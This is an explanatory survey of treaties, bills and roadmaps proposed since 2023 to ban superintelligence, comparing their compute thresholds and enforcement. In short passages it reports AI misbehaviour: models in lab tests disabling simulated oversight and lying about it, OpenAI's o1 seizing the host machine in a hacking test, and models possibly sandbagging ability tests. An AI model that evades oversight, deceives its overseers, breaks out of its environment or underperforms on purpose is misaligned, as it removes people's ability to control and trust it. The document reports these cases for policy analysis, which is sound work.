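# Treaties and Bans Proposed to Prevent Superintelligence and Self-Improving AI

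## What do these proposals want to prohibit, and why?

Since 2023, advocacy groups and researchers have published draft treaties, policy plans and short signed statements calling for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several would also forbid AI that takes over the research needed to build its own successors. Chatbots already on the market, self-driving cars and medical software would mostly stay legal. No government has adopted any of the proposals.

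The proposals differ on what to ban and for how long, but they rest on largely the same argument: companies are trying to build superintelligence, nobody knows how to control it, a single failure might be permanent, and no company or country can safely stop alone. Critics dispute each of these claims.

### The terms

A superintelligent system would outdo the best Go player, the best virologist and the best military planner. A program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else is therefore not superintelligent. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that a superintelligent system might also work hundreds of times faster than people, and so supplant whole companies or nations.

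*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI so capable that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody could safely test for this, the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A bill in the US Congress from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders is broader. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

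Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive tasks. A single system could, for example, keep a firm's accounts and translate its contracts, as a capable adult could with training. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, try to measure it by giving AI the test batteries that psychologists use on people and computing a score, where 100% matches a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and most others, arguing that human cognition is not itself general. Scher and colleagues mostly avoid this dispute by basing their limits on the amount of computation used. They aim to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

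People fear this automation, which they call recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. For example, a model might find a way to halve the cost of training its successor. The successor, a better researcher, would then find the next saving sooner. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

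Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, counts only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. That definition excludes a chatbot that misbehaves until its maker fixes it, but would include an AI that copied itself to servers its developer could not find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes control that people cede passively, as might happen if a ministry relied on AI for so many decisions that no official could take them back. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice, which describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

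Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, so it would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴. Ten thousand H100s would need 28 hours at full speed, but real training runs reach perhaps half that speed.

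Most of the proposals would regulate or forbid training above a compute threshold, according to a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They use compute because more of it in training tends to produce more capable models, and because inspectors can count the specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. The treaty thresholds in the review start as low as 10²¹ FLOP, while the EU's AI Act puts its extra duties on models above 10²⁵. The link between compute and capability is only an observed regularity, though, and it changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years (10²⁴ divided by 3⁵), and a fixed threshold would let through more capable models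 every year.

### From the pause letter to the draft agreement

- 22 March 2023: Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) ask all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023: AI scientists and heads of labs rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, in a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public.
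- October 2023: Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose a Multinational AGI Consortium, an international body to develop the most advanced AI.
- November 2023: Miotti and Akash Wasil draft a treaty that would cap training compute worldwide.
- 2024: Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two co-authors publish *A Narrow Path*, a policy roadmap.
- 5 March 2025: Aguirre publishes *Keep the Future Human*, with a plan for hard caps on compute.
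- March 2025: Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt training only if auditors find the risk unacceptable.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* opens for signature, calling for a prohibition with two conditions for lifting it.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues at MIRI publish a full draft agreement, article by article.

The extinction statement of spring 2023 named a danger but no remedy, which is part of why Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could sign it beside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited scientists. The pause letter of the same spring, which has drawn more than 31,000 signatures, asked labs to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop, but the labs did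 not pause. Staff of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio and others. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause covered neither AI research in general nor products already on sale, and that a compute threshold could give "more powerful than GPT-4" a definite meaning. It also acknowledges that the governance the institute wanted would take longer than six months.

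### The argument, and who disputes it

Many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade, as the preamble to the 2025 statement notes. Whether they will succeed is less clear. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes the idea that superintelligence is inevitable as a story promoted by technology's "prophets", who cast themselves as humanity's only protectors. His criticism weakens the case for a ban less than it might seem, because Aguirre also calls superintelligence "far from inevitable", and a ban would make no sense if it were inevitable.

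The urgency of a ban depends partly on how close companies are to building superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on work published before December 2025, described agents that reliably failed on longer tasks, though the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate the length more than triples in a year, so a finding about what agents cannot do may not hold for long. These agents are not superintelligent, but their rapid improvement weakens the argument that there is plenty of time.

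The claim that nobody knows how to control such a system rests on how developers make AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model scores well. Engineers cannot reliably read a goal from the weights or write one into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its training scores could not have revealed the mistake. In other laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. Scher and colleagues add that developers still cannot stop users from using prompts to get past models' safeguards, which should be a far easier problem.

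The behaviour seen in these tests is far from that of a superintelligence escaping control. According to the same safety report, the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and the evidence does not settle whether these tendencies would grow into something worse. Some experts think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others, including a team at Anthropic, hope to have AI do much of the work of making later AI safe. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while AIs strong enough to solve it would be more dangerous to build. This is a reason to doubt the plan, though they do not claim to have refuted it. Aguirre goes further, arguing that superhuman AI would be uncontrollable by its nature, and that even if it did what its makers wanted, it would create a risk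 of war and extreme concentration of power.

Supporters of a ban think even an unlikely catastrophe can justify one. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks, though most put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk is far higher than society accepts elsewhere, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

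That comparison depends largely on irreversibility. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most AI-assisted disasters, including wars and engineered pandemics, but not a system able to disempower it permanently. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the world has lived with those failures, but even one unsafe superintelligence would be too many. Because no one can reliably predict how much training would produce a dangerous model, Scher and colleagues want to stop well short of that point. Once such a model exists, authorities would have to police the machines that run it as well as those that train new ones.

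In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues against waiting for "another warning shot". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both the risk of waiting too long and the risk that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Much of the disagreement over timing seems to depend on whether the danger would emerge in stages, with time to respond, or all at once.

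The last part of the argument is that the remedy has to be international, because a company or country that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A deal between the two countries that they did not enforce elsewhere might gain a couple of years. The six-month estimate undercuts the Future of Life Institute's 2023 claim that six months was too short for others to catch up.

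Many people instead conclude from the same facts that a state would be foolish to stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence worth over $53 billion shortly after the 2025 statement came out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the underlying assumption that a moratorium must run against a state's self-interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether anyone could verify a moratorium and whether states would tolerate the monitoring, and suggests that channeling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities.

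A reader could accept all four steps and still prefer another remedy, such as licensing or a joint international project. Scher and colleagues judge a ban to be better than the AI race, but they are fairly open about its drawbacks. A ban would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead. It would also risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse.

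### Four kinds of restriction

People use "pause" and "ban" loosely for rules that work quite differently, mainly in what ends the restriction.

A pause lasts for a stated time, such as the six months proposed in the 2023 letter. Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a fixed term is trivial to verify and has good precedent. Its weakness is that it ends on a set date whether or not safety has improved. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the interval preparing a larger development effort.

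Under a conditional halt, training continues until an agreed body finds the risk unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues propose a version in which developers above a compute threshold submit to audits and a network of AI safety institutes can order a stop. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The halt therefore depends on their tests, and the British institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

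Under a prohibition with conditions for lifting, nobody may build the banned systems until someone has shown that they are safe. The 2025 statement asks for broad scientific consensus and strong public support. Scher and colleagues suggest, among other conditions, a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend), and they expect the wait could last decades. Finke thinks it would be hard to decide when such conditions are met. A council of experts might weigh mass unemployment against extinction differently from the governments that appointed it, and governments that foresee this may refuse to join. A narrower list of technical problems to solve, modeled on the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, would give the council less discretion.

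A permanent ban has no conditions for lifting it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the Casar–Sanders bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI but pause other advanced AI only until federal safeguards exist, so it combines two of the four kinds. Finke's example of the permanent position is a 2023 text by Aguirre, but by March 2025 Aguirre allowed that humanity might one day choose to build more powerful systems once it understands how to do so safely.

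Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end even a "permanent" treaty if they all consent, and in narrow circumstances one of them can withdraw because conditions have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks a likely trigger would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking those inside it. A ban with conditions for lifting it would have no model among the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed, since none of them spells out when its purpose has been met and the whole treaty should lapse. Finke recommends a fixed initial term, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for going further, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

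## What did the first draft treaties of 2023 and 2024 propose?

Most of the early drafts appeared in the autumn of 2023, around the time Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. All of them would set a legal limit on training compute low enough to stop a company from training another GPT-4. Some would ban everyone from training above the limit, while others would reserve the most powerful AI for a single international laboratory.

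Their agreement on compute is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors overlap. Andrea Miotti helped write three of the texts and borrowed from a fourth, by Tolga Bilge. Miotti and Bilge have both worked for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Miotti and Wasil's treaty

Miotti and Akash Wasil took parts of their Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives the full text. Each state would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, whether civilian or military. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP could continue if they showed that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. National governments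 would write those rules, so they would in effect do the licensing.

The ban on possession goes further than a halt to training. GPT-4 was already on sale and was well above the upper threshold, so on a literal reading the United States would have had to make OpenAI delete it. The lower threshold would bring many university groups and small firms under regulation, since one H100 chip at full speed passes 10²¹ FLOP in under two weeks.

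A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use. Miotti defines human-level AI by its performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" but gives no test for it, so governments could disagree about whether today's chatbots, or any systems at all, qualify.

The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expects them to lower as algorithms improve. They would also negotiate to create an international agency that would take over adjusting the limits. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

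Enforcement is the treaty's weakest part. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, practise stopping a training run, and negotiate "in good faith" over letting in independent investigators. They would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto any action. The text sets no penalties. The treaty would take effect once any two countries ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry, and a state could leave on six months' notice.

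### One laboratory for the world

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a policy paper aimed at the British summit, proposes a stronger institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Only MAGIC would be allowed to train models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies working well below that limit would notice no change. Developers below the limit but closer to it would have to convince a regulator that MAGIC had certified their model's extinction risk as acceptably low.

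This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as in nuclear power. Miotti suggests evidence a company might offer, such as that defeating its model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000, but concedes that experts do not know how to demonstrate safety. A strict regulator might therefore approve nothing, which would turn the middle tier into a ban as well.

MAGIC would also set the 10²⁴ limit and revise it. A limit set too high might let a company build AGI legally, and one set too low would hold back harmless research (the paper's text swaps the two). To justify the starting figure, Miotti cites GPT-4's score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, forecasts of AGI within a few years, and a 1998 projection that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s. These support a cap near or below the level of the best models of 2023, but not 10²⁴ in particular, though Miotti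 adds that most AI development needs far less than that.

The paper describes how to pressure violators, which the treaty does not. Officials would have a "kill switch", a way to quickly contact developers and cloud companies and order them to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Regular drills would test it, perhaps by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips, and possibly sanctions. Miotti hoped most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of the summit, but none did.

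*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a laboratory whose scientists would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and keep within known bounds. They would move to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. If they could not prove this, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The building would have no connection to the internet, and staff would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and the threat of prison for leaks. The paper suggests Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. Member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medical treatments.

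To enforce the monopoly, governments would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That is too optimistic, because Google trains its models in its own data centres and would be reporting on itself. For the longer term, the paper proposes a register of advanced chips, with export controls against states that break the rules or refuse to join.

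Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside but acknowledge other weaknesses. Putting all the research in one place might slow it down, so they would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They also worry that the laboratory could discover a way to get the same ability out of a smaller model, which, if it leaked, would let someone else build a far more capable large one. Their evidence that secrets can be kept is the Manhattan Project, a poor example because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

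### Bilge's treaty and the PauseAI proposal

Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (2023) also has a laboratory, but limits the compute it can use for a model. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The laboratory would also research alignment, and an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission would oversee the arrangement. An open letter on Bilge's other site, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, asks for much the same things, including a procedure to lower the thresholds over time and a commission to monitor compliance. The letter's four core components don't include a penalty, but the treaty it asks for would give people access to models within estimated safe limits, so that countries had less reason to race.

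The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes that every member of the United Nations sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but no laboratory. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, for example one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It would also have to approve each release, after testing for dangerous capabilities. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety "can be guaranteed", so the pause would be permanent if that turned out to be impossible.

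PauseAI's proposal counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. The proposal has no schedule for revising these numbers, but the capability test would still apply if training became cheaper. PauseAI expects that training a potential superintelligence may one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, so it suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, and perhaps progress in chips. These limits would be far more intrusive than a compute cap, because they would restrict what scientists may publish and what chipmakers may sell. PauseAI lists many ways to catch a secret training run, from energy monitoring to rewards for whistleblowers, but no penalty for a state that allows one.

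| Draft | Oversight begins | Only an international laboratory may go above | Nobody may go above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty by Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | no laboratory exemption | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| *Taking control*, Miotti | a lower line, no figure | 10²⁴ FLOP | no limit |
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | a lower line, no figure | 10²⁴ FLOP | no limit |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
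| PauseAI | about 1 billion parameters | no laboratory exemption | 10²⁵ FLOP, unless safety is guaranteed |

### Why the drafts measure compute

People fear a model's capabilities, but nobody can test those before the model exists. Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing finished models is too late, because a system might become dangerous during training. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can track the compute used during the run and order the developer to stop.

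The United Nations' brief for governments, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), points out that inspectors can measure compute from chips' speed, memory and connections to each other, and that only a few companies have enough for the largest models. Hausenloy and colleagues cite researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough compute to train a state-of-the-art model. A compute limit also covers any kind of AI, because a company that gave up language models for a new design would still need chips.

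The alternatives are harder to use. Scholefield and colleagues report that a model's parameter count tracks its compute but is harder to monitor. There is no standard way to measure the amount and quality of training data or to quantify a model's design. PauseAI's test of expected capability comes closest to measuring the danger, but the group acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict.

Still, more compute does not reliably make a model more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the compute limit over time to keep up with better methods. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which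 would be difficult for a conference that meets once a year.

Researchers disagree about whether the compute count should include only the main training run or also later refinement and the compute a model uses when answering. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers do most training in shorter number formats, so a final text would have to explain how to convert them. These details matter because a company near the limit will choose the counting method that keeps it legal.

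### Which systems they would have stopped

The research group Epoch AI estimates the training compute of published models. Its figures show how far down the drafts' limits reach:

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²³ (Bilge's laboratory line) | Above 10²⁴ (Miotti's cap) | Above 10²⁵ (PauseAI) | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ (Bilge's full ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest version | 7.2 × 10²³ | yes | no | no | no |
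| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | yes | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes | yes | yes |

GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as Miotti's cap allows. It also exceeds PauseAI's compute limit, even though PauseAI meant to stop only systems more powerful than GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 outperforms GPT-4 but took less than half the compute that PauseAI would allow, so only the test of expected capability could have ruled it out.

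GPT-4 falls just under the limit for Bilge's full ban, but the estimate is too rough to be sure. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from hardware and training time, and rates the figure as low-precision. Another of its methods, which infers compute from test scores, was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it against models whose compute it knew. Outsiders can tell that Grok 4 is far over every limit in the table, but for a model close to a limit, inspectors would need the developer's own records.

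In 2023, a cap at 10²⁴ would have removed a few leading products. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10²⁵, ten times that cap. It also found that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, Grok 4, used 500 times the cap. It projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. Adopting the early limits now would mean either withdrawing many of the models people use or exempting existing ones. Even so, the total ban in the 2025 MIRI draft also starts at 10²⁴, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

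### Should one laboratory be exempt?

Hausenloy and colleagues see the laboratory as a way to end a ban that might otherwise be permanent. Its scientists could learn to control powerful AI without competitors rushing them. The laboratory also gives countries a reason to sign, since a state with no hope of winning the AI race would gain a say in the technology and a share of its benefits.

But if nobody knows how to control these systems, neither do MAGIC's scientists. Guards and an isolated network would keep thieves out but would do less about a system that its makers could not control. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on the laboratory to go no further until it has proved its models safe, but they admit that there is little evidence so far for the safer designs they have in mind. An exemption also makes the ban harder to defend politically, because governments will ask why work that is safe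 enough for one laboratory is forbidden to their own projects.

MAGIC would also have a conflict of interest, because it would set the limits, certify the regulators, build the most advanced AI and help decide whether its own work was safe enough to continue. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, inspects nuclear facilities but builds no weapons. Miotti and Wasil's treaty has a milder version of this problem. It bans everyone, including the future agency, from going above 10²⁴ FLOP, but lets the agency research powerful AI and lift the ban based on its own evidence.

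Scholefield and colleagues allow no such exemption in their treaty. Bilge's draft falls between the two and is easier to defend than MAGIC, because the laboratory would have its own limit. That limit protects people only if it is set below the level at which models become dangerous. More than ten commercial models have since passed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without a catastrophe, so Bilge's figure was probably cautious for the methods of 2023, though nobody knows how much higher it could safely have been.

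## How do the policy roadmaps plan to prevent superintelligence?

The early treaties relied on a compute limit, which would become less effective as training methods improved. Two later roadmaps keep a limit but add other rules in case it fails. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, from October 2024, adds bans on particular kinds of AI and licences for large models. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, from March 2025, adds controls built into chips and heavy legal liability for developers.

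### A Narrow Path's three phases

*A Narrow Path* aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Its lead author, Miotti, explained the figure on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in the episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said that setting a fixed number made the authors check whether their measures would hold for that long, not just whether they would help. Miotti expects superintelligence within 3 to 15 years if nobody intervenes, and thinks 20 years would give governments time to build new institutions, which usually takes longer than planned.

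A reader who checked the plan's introduction found good support for only about half of its factual claims. For example, the introduction cites an article whose author gave ChatGPT an IQ test as evidence that AI can rival humanity. The poor sourcing weakens the plan's case for urgency more than the design itself.

In Phase 0, countries pass laws against the most dangerous kinds of AI. In Phase 1, they set up international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo those laws. In Phase 2, scientists learn to build AI that is powerful and controllable but not superintelligent.

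David Wood chaired a webinar on the plan and collected the audience's questions in *The Narrow Path – questions and answers* (2024), on the blog dw2. One participant worried that by the end of Phase 0 one or two states or people might already dominate the world. Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust replied that work on Phase 1 could start early, but that the pause had to come first. Wood likes the Phase 0 rules because they let ordinary AI keep improving, but he would keep a wider pause as a fallback.

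Phase 2 depends on a science of intelligence that does not exist yet. Developers can predict that a larger model will be better, but not which skills it will gain. Miotti hopes for something like a thermometer for intelligence, which would let engineers estimate what level is dangerous and stay safely below it. Gus Docker, the podcast's host, objected that engineers often build first and work out the theory later, as with the steam engine. Miotti answered that people can learn from a factory explosion but might not survive the first failure of a superintelligence.

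### What Phase 0 would forbid

Phase 0 would ban AI that improves other AI at machine speed, since such a system could outgrow every other limit. It would also ban systems that can break out of their developers' environment. Miotti's example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a faulty exercise in a 2024 hacking test. In response, it gained control of the machine hosting the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that. The model got past one barrier but never left the server, and people disagree about whether that counts as an escape. Miotti would have outside inspectors decide such cases and would require companies to prove that their models cannot break out.

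Developers would also have to show, before release, what a system can and cannot do. This is fairly easy for a program that reads cancer scans, because it was trained only on medical images and cannot run code. It is much harder for a chatbot, since people may still be discovering its abilities a year after release. Miotti thinks a developer could at least rule out a particular danger, for example by showing that a model was not trained on any chemistry and had not learned any indirectly from other text. That would be difficult to prove for a model trained on much of the internet.

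Large models would need licences as well. ControlAI has since turned the plan into briefs for particular countries and draft bills for Britain and the United States, according to ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*. The American brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes three licences:

- **Training licence:** Developers need one for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have included GPT-4. They must submit plans for managing its risks and for shutting it down.
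- **Compute licence:** Data centres and cloud companies need one above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- **Application licence:** Companies need one to build a product on a licensed model, and must declare its purpose. Approval is automatic if the product closely resembles a licensed one and adds no significant capability.

The compute licence would start at about 100 H100 chips. A data centre of that size would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the regulator would know about the data centre long before it could finish training a large model.

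Miotti would also set a fairly high cap on the total computing power of each data centre. Anyone planning an illegal run would then have to smuggle in more chips, and inspectors could calculate how long the run would take, much as they estimate how quickly a country could build a nuclear bomb.

Because better methods could produce a dangerous model with little compute, the plan adds an ability test. If an AI outperforms human remote workers, the regulator treats it as having crossed the compute threshold. Miotti's 2023 treaty offered no such test for human-level AI. Governments would still have to agree on the tasks. A model might also deliberately do badly on them, a problem known as sandbagging that is raised in Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, which came from an event that invited people to find faults in the plan.

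The test is also hard to reconcile with Miotti's forecast that AI will automate most labour during the 20 years, even without superintelligence. That could happen under the test only if many specialised systems did the work or the regulator licensed general ones fairly freely.

### The regulator's powers

The American brief would turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent agency. Commissioners from both parties would run it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and fees from AI companies could pay for it. An expert board would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. The agency could enforce the bans on dangerous capabilities even for models too small to need a licence.

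One of those bans needs redrafting because, as worded, it would forbid a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which is the reverse of what ControlAI evidently means.

The brief mentions no fines or prison terms, so the agency would enforce its rules mainly by refusing licences and ordering shutdowns. Neither would do much to deter an unlicensed company from training a model in secret. Miotti separately supports making developers liable for harm and would leave borderline cases to the courts.

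A commenter on *A Narrow Path* questioned the plan to have cloud companies or developers operate the "kill switch" for a dangerous model, since a shutdown would cost them money and they might hesitate. The commenter suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue over needless shutdowns, but noted that the plan may intend something similar once chips have built-in controls. Until then, a board that can order a shutdown still depends on the company to carry it out.

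### International institutions in Phase 1

An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would track large stocks of chips and check that members enforced the safety rules. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions. Miotti would also ban developers from publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful models, because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copied it.

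The plan revives the international laboratory from the 2023 drafts and names it the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). GUARD could do more advanced research than private companies, and member states would share the benefits once it had proved the results safe. Docker asked whether a country such as Nigeria would receive those benefits, since a method for designing medicines might also help someone design a virus. Miotti conceded that GUARD might release some discoveries only to member governments. Apart Research's project also found that the treaty gave states too little reason to join.

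An Executive Board would resemble the UN Security Council, with major members holding permanent seats and vetoes. A participant in Wood's webinar objected that a veto would make wide compliance impossible, and blamed the veto for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Whitfield thought states could agree much faster if they kept their vetoes, and suggested a quick first treaty for the pause and a stronger one later. History arguably supports Whitfield, because the Soviet Union opposed Baruch's demand that states give up the veto over punishments.

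Some people fear this much international control more than they fear superintelligence. Miotti replies that governments already forbid people to build nuclear weapons in their backyards. If dangerous AI spread to every household, containing it would take far more surveillance than watching a few large data centres would now. This is a good argument for acting early, but it depends on dangerous models continuing to need large data centres.

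### The limits in Keep the Future Human

Aguirre would use hard limits on compute to block superintelligence. AGI might need less compute than any limit that governments would accept, so he would use liability and regulation to discourage companies from building it until they can control it.

*Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes capping the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would restrict how capable a system can become. It would also restrict how fast systems can work by limiting each one to 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

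About 100,000 H100s at full speed would reach the speed limit. Training a model at half that speed, the same chips would perform 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and take about 230 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The speed limit covers running a model but not training it, so a company with more chips could legally reach 10²⁷ FLOP sooner.

No model had been trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre chose that number as the limit. Grok 4, released a few months later, used about half as much. Epoch AI had found that training compute was growing fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest training runs passed the limit around the end of 2025. The limit was meant not to affect existing models, but it would now probably affect some of them.

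In *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, a model's total compute includes its training run, any later refinement, the compute other models used to prepare its data, and the compute used to produce the answer. If a company trains a large model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with another 3 × 10²⁶, the smaller model counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That breaks the limit, although the model would be legal if only its own training run counted.

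However, the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the data, so a company could hire people to edit AI-written text and then claim that the compute used to generate it no longer counts.

### From an American pause to an international agency

Aguirre gives an example of how governments could introduce the limits:

1. The US government asks companies to start no training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. The government urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
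2. Within about a year, companies operating in the United States register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chipmakers add controls to their hardware.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency to oversee AI. Members restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stay out.
4. Chips report their use directly to the agency, and the agreed limits become law in member countries. The agency can lower them as methods improve, or raise them if developers can prove that their systems are safe.

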